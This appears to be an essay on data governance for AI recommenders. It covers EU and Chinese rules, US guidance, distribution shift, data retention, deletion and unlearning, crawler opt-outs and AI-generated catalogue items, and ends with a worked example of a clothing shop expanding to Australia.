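The most detailed finding on a recommender followed on November 6, 2026. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more and more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness or body image. This is a feedback loop in one person's feed. The Commission preliminarily concluded that TikTok had neither adequately assessed the risk nor done enough to reduce it.

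The Commission also proposed changes to the data the recommender uses. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations* reports that TikTok could stop using viewing time as a signal, give more weight to preferences users state themselves and test the algorithm regularly. The Commission considers the "not interested" button too weak because viewing time counts for more. The audit by Kaplan and colleagues partly supports this view, because the button worked but watching videos on the topic again often undid its effect.

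TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. If the Commission confirms its conclusions, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. None of these cases depends on a loss of accuracy, so a recommender that predicts perfectly what a distressed teenager will watch next could still break the law.

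The two EU laws can also apply to the same platform. Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office has had sole authority under the AI Act over AI systems built into very large platforms. If a social network targets job advertisements, its recommender will come under the Digital Services Act's risk rules and, from December 2027, may also come under the AI Act's data rules.

### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

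China has had specific rules for recommenders since March 2022, when its *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services* took effect. The rules apply to ordinary feeds as well as to sensitive uses. Providers must regularly review their algorithms, models, data and results, and may not design models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

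Some of the provisions cover data on individual users. A provider may not record illegal or harmful topics as a user's interests and then recommend content on that basis. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations and to select or delete the labels a provider has attached to them. Services able to influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the authorities within ten working days of launch. The provisions overlap with the Digital Services Act, but they also serve state control of content, since they require providers to promote "mainstream values".

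Separate rules from 2023 cover public services that generate text, images or other content, and therefore many vision-language models. Providers must take effective measures to make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Under a 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, staff inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 98% must be acceptable. They check for illegal or harmful content, so a collection could pass even if it were ten years old or lacked pictures of rural homes. Neither the recommendation rules nor the 2023 rules mention distribution shift.

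### Guidance and planned updates in the United States

The United States relies more on voluntary guidance, with exceptions such as the law on TikTok. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It covers data, models and outcomes throughout a system's life, and addresses shift more directly than the EU laws do. It warns that training data may become outdated for the setting in which a system is used, and that systems may need more frequent maintenance because of "data, model, or concept drift". It advises developers to document how far results generalise beyond the conditions of development and to monitor systems in use, but NIST does not penalise companies that ignore this advice.

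California's law AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including when they collected it. The law does not limit how old the data can be.

The rules for medical devices deal most directly with updates. A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a device. Since 2022, US law has allowed the agency to approve some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. FDA guidance from 2024 recommends three parts:

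1. A description of the planned changes.
2. The methods for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks.

For example, a company might plan to retrain its image model for detecting pneumonia whenever hospitals adopt a new type of scanner. The plan could require testing the retrained model on a new set of labelled scans kept separate from the training data. The model would have to find at least 90% of cases and do no worse than the old one on images from older scanners. If the update passes, the company can release it without another application; otherwise, the old model stays in use.

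Such a plan governs the data, the model and the result together. The agency reviews the plan once, but the manufacturer must apply the plan's tests to every update. The manufacturer does not have to propose a plan, and an approved plan covers only the changes it describes. If the pneumonia model was approved for adults, the company must apply again to sell it for children. A separate January 2025 draft on managing AI devices over their lifetime identifies data drift as a possible cause of declining performance and recommends monitoring for it.

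## What the evidence implies for data governance

The case for legal duties on training data depends on two premises:

1. A model's accuracy depends on how well its training data match the data it meets in use.
2. That match changes over time and from place to place.

If both are true, a single check of the data before release cannot certify a system for its whole life.

Experiments support the first premise well for image-text models. CLIP, for example, became much worse at recognising drawings when researchers removed them from its training data. The evidence is weaker for recommenders, because tests on later data usually change several things at once. The second premise holds almost everywhere, but the speed of change varies. Most of the users and videos in one Kuaishou log changed from one day to the next, while Shopee's data mostly fluctuated around a stable average. A check may therefore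 stay valid for a while, but how long depends on the service.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows how a certified system can fail. It studied classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough, using requests to a chat assistant. When requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30% of traffic, accuracy on the answered requests fell to 75%. Reweighting restored accuracy to 94%, but the system then answered fewer than half of all requests. Reweighting could not help with concept shift.

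The argument does not show that any particular duty would help. A duty must also reveal or reduce a loss at a reasonable cost.

### Five possible duties

The evidence supports recording the date and source of data, since the experiments on dated and mixed datasets showed that both affect what CLIP learns. *dashi* (2026), which presents software for detecting shifts in clinical data, also recommends treating an abrupt change as the boundary between two versions of a dataset. Otherwise a developer may mix the two periods and get a misleading test score.

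The burden would fall on whoever collects the data, and it is small at the time of collection. At 100 bytes each, the web addresses of 12.8 billion pages take up about 1.3 terabytes. Recovering them later may be impossible. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs that gives each image's address but not that of the page it appeared on. Among samples from the 50 most common domains, 46% came from content delivery networks and hosting services, whose addresses do not show who published the image.

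**Naming the population and period that data represent.** A dataset can be representative only of a particular population and period, such as adults who bought clothes online in Germany in 2026. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) points out that calling data "representative" does not identify what they represent. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a study of skin cancer detection, adds that even data that perfectly represent one population do not show how well a model will perform in another.

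The developer would have to obtain information about the target population. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that nobody can show that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. A company with a new product has this problem, so it may only be able to state its assumption about the population and check it after launch.

Inverse propensity scoring requires every item to have some chance of being shown, which a platform can ensure by showing some items at random. Suppose a shop fills a million recommendation slots a day, and shoppers click on 5% of its usual recommendations but 1% of random ones. Filling 1% of the slots at random would lower daily clicks from 50,000 to 49,600, or by 0.8%. The shop would lose some sales, and its customers would see some poor recommendations. With 100,000 products, each would appear at random only once every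 ten days on average. The random slots would provide enough data to compare two recommenders overall but not to judge a single product. A video platform would also have to limit the random choice to videos that had passed moderation.

Developers need to test recommenders on both later data and incomplete data, because robustness to one kind of shift does not reliably carry over to another, according to the survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025). Leave-one-out tests leak later information into training, and when content was missing, several multimodal recommenders performed worse than one that uses no content. The main burden on developers is computation, including a final retraining on the newest data.

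**Setting an expiry date on tests and audits.** Mosnar and colleagues found that several results of earlier TikTok audits no longer held. Repeating an audit takes months of work, and TikTok banned accounts in Italy so quickly that no audit was possible there. Platforms pay for the audits that EU law requires, while independent researchers must fund their own. The evidence does not establish how long a result should count as valid. A regulator could set a maximum validity period for each type of service and end it early after a major change, such as a new model or market.

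Recording the dates and sources of data and testing models on later data have the strongest evidence relative to the effort they require. Showing users some items at random has a strong theoretical basis, but it would make some of their recommendations less relevant.

### Fresh data and short retention

Privacy law in the EU and elsewhere requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose. This may be compatible with recommenders' need for fresh data, because they may not need to keep the data for long. Verachtert, Michiels and Goethals (2022), in *Are We Forgetting Something?*, trained recommenders on only the latest part of a log and searched for the best length for that part. The table shows their results for a simple method that recommends items similar to those a user has viewed.

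| Log | Total length | Best training period | NDCG@10, all data | NDCG@10, best period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adressa, news | 7 days | 5 hours | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| NEWS, news | 7 days | 2 hours | 0.013 | 0.049 |
| Yoochoose, shopping | 182 days | 10 days | 0.165 | 0.178 |
| RETAIL, shopping | 98 days | 37 days | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| CosmeticsShop, shopping | 152 days | 99 days | 0.049 | 0.049 |

Live tests on two news sites supported the offline results. On one site, shortening the training period for lists of popular articles from three hours to one raised the click rate by 7%. On the other, the click rate was 7% to 8% higher with a two-hour period than with six or ten hours.

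These results do not show that shops can delete everything after a few months. No log was longer than 182 days, so the study could not test whether last December's orders help predict this December's. The limit applied only to training, and the models could still use older entries in a user's history when making recommendations. *Is Sliding Window All You Need?* (2026) concludes that the value of old events depends on how quickly users' behaviour changes. A regulator could ask a company to justify its retention period by testing several lengths on its own data.

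Companies could also keep less of each user's history. Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, searched for the smallest part of each history that preserved a set share of the recommender's score. To preserve 98% of the score, a simple neighbour method needed 16% to 49% of the data, depending on the dataset, and a stronger method called EASE needed 49% to 67%. To preserve the full score, EASE needed about 98% of the data. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the model and the target score. The search also compares each reduced history with the full one, so a platform has to collect the data before it can learn which parts it didn't need.

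A target for average performance can also hide harm to individuals. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (2020) found that some users' recommendations became much worse even when average performance held up.

### Deletion requests

Deleting a person's data from a log does not remove what a model has already learned from it. For *ERASE*, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) interviewed team leaders at European companies whose recommenders serve millions of users. At these companies, deletions take effect in the model only at the next weekly or monthly retraining.

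*Machine unlearning* is meant to do this faster by adjusting the finished model to behave as if it had never seen the deleted data. Lubitzsch and colleagues tested seven methods and found most of them too slow or too unreliable for real use. In one test, users of a grocery service asked it to delete their purchases from a sensitive category, such as alcohol. After unlearning with SCIF, the most consistent method overall, the share of these users who still saw such products in their top 20 recommendations was 45 percentage points higher than after full retraining. In a similar test on film ratings, the difference was less than one percentage point.

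Deletion can also change what other people see. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, removing a single interaction changed every user's list. *TRU* (2026) tested larger deletions on two multimodal clothing recommenders. After full retraining, products linked to the deleted users appeared in top-20 lists 12.4% less often with one model and 18.3% less often with the other. Some of this change may come from randomness in training.

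These side effects are a poor reason to refuse a deletion request, since nobody is entitled to better recommendations from another person's data. If the company retrains regularly, each new model will include recent behaviour and leave out deleted records. The company should also count deletions, because if most requests come from one group of users, the remaining log will represent that group less well.

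### Websites that block crawlers

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away. By September 2025, 9.5% of the million most popular sites blocked the crawler of Common Crawl, a web archive used in many training sets, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025).

The sites that opt out of AI training are not a random sample. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) found that, across 3.4 million sites in five countries, the share opting out ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. Defaults set by shop platforms and hosting companies accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs, so one company's default can determine whether product photographs from thousands of local shops enter a training set. Developers may also underestimate how much data opt-outs remove if they measure it with Common Crawl's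 own list of sites, which missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

The best measurement of how opt-outs affect models comes from text. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained with and without the 8% of text that came from sites that had opted out. Average scores on ten general tests were 42.8% without that text and 42.5% with it. Also removing 1,158 news publishers barely changed the average (42.6%), probably because other sites had republished much of the news. In biomedicine, however, excluding the major publishers lowered performance.

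Images may be harder to replace than text. Other sites often report the same news in different words, but a photograph of a local product may have no substitute. A developer who respects opt-outs can record which countries and subjects the opt-outs affect most, then license pictures to fill the gaps.

Consent can also change after data are collected, which creates a problem for older collections. In CommonPool, 60% of the samples from the 50 most common domains came from sites whose terms forbid scraping. Among samples from sites with crawler rules, 28% came from sites that now block Common Crawl completely, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners added the block after the data were collected. Such collections often consist of links, so a picture deleted at its source drops out of the dataset, as *LAION-5B* (2022) explains. Two developers who download the same collection in different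 years will train on different pictures, so they need to record the download date too.

### Items made by AI

AI-made products can change a catalogue much faster than they change the interaction log. Half of new uploads to the music service Deezer were fully AI-generated by 2026, according to Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. But VICE's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams As AI Music Uploads Reach* reports that AI-generated tracks received only 1% to 3% of streams, and that 85% of those streams were fraudulent. Genuine plays of these tracks would then make up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

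The share is probably low partly because Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations. It had excluded more than 42 million by October, according to the company (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Listeners are often unaware of these tracks. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's internal data indicated that 57% had some. These counts depend on Deezer's detector and leave out any tracks it misses.

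Text is harder to separate by origin. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) describes users who polish their own reviews with AI and platforms that generate reviews for training. A single "AI-made" label would treat these reviews alike, although the polished ones still express a real customer's opinion. Platforms can record the difference most easily when a review arrives. They should also test any correction over several rounds of retraining, since *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) cites simulations in which fixes worked at first but later failed.

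### Objections to data duties

Some failures have little to do with training data. For example, vision-language models did badly on enlarged pictures, possibly because of a fault in image processing. A law that covered only training data could make a developer collect more photographs and leave the fault in place. This is a good reason to require tests of the whole system, which can reveal a failure whatever its cause.

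A broader objection is that regulators should ignore the data and monitor results. Results are what matter to users, and developers would be free to choose the cheapest way to improve them. Rules about data can also require useless work. When recommending short videos, 10 of 19 multimodal recommenders were more accurate without any images or text, so more complete descriptions might not have helped them.

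Monitoring finds a problem only after users have met it. In *Available Guardrails*, monitoring caught a small change in the right answers only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks. It also cannot judge items that a system never shows. Monitoring may be enough for a film recommender, where a bad suggestion does little harm, but checks before release are worth the extra cost for job advertisements or medical images. Some data duties also make monitoring more informative, since dates help explain a decline and showing items at random provides evidence on neglected ones. Woods (2022), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, advises companies to check the data first, then track performance and set a retraining schedule.

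Documentation can also become a formality. LAION-5B came with a score for how likely each picture was to have a watermark. When Lee and colleagues checked a sample by hand at the usual threshold, only 34% of the flagged pictures had one, and the score missed about half of the pictures that did. Regulators can reduce this risk by checking a random sample and by asking for facts that an outsider can verify, such as dates and page addresses. A general claim that the data are "diverse and representative" is much harder to disprove.

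Most of the evidence comes from small public datasets, some of which represent real services poorly. Large companies have far more data and may retrain every hour. Evidence from Shopee, Spotify, ByteDance and the two news sites shows that changing data matter in production too, but it comes from a few companies that chose what to publish. Overall, the evidence supports a duty for companies to measure the performance loss on their own services, but not a fixed legal limit such as a maximum age for data or a maximum drop in accuracy.

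### Example: a shop enters a new country

Suppose a German clothing shop opens in Australia on June 1 with a recommender trained on two years of German orders. In June, Germans buy sandals while Australians buy coats. The same purchase history in the same month therefore calls for a different recommendation in Australia, which is an example of concept shift.

| Approach | Check | What it could miss |
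|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | compare the log with a named target, such as Australian shoppers from June to August | differences in taste between customers who look alike on paper |
| Documentation | record the country and date of every order and product photograph | how much accuracy the move will cost |
| Testing before release | test on later German orders and with descriptions missing, then run a small Australian pilot | changes after the pilot |
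| Random display | show random products in 1% of slots from the first day | reliable results for any single product |
| Outcome monitoring | track the hit rate each week, for each group of shoppers | early losses, and losses in small groups |
| Expiry | stop relying on the German results at launch, and repeat the Australian test each season | sudden changes within a season |

The first two checks take little work and would reveal the problem before launch, since the log contains no Australian orders and its June orders all come from summer. Shifting the German calendar by six months would fix only part of the problem. The model would treat June in Australia like December in Germany, so it would recommend coats, but also Christmas gifts, which Australians buy in December.

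Monitoring alone would be slower. Suppose the hit rate was 20% in Germany and is 17% in Australia, where the shop has 200 customers a day. After five days and 1,000 customers, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, just small enough to detect the drop. For a group that makes up 5% of customers, the same precision takes 100 days, which is longer than the Australian winter.

The shop could learn more from the same customers by randomly showing half of them the past week's Australian bestsellers instead of the German model's recommendations. If the model does no better than the bestsellers, the shop has little reason to keep using the model. After a year, the shop will have local orders from every season and can test whether the German data still improve its recommendations.
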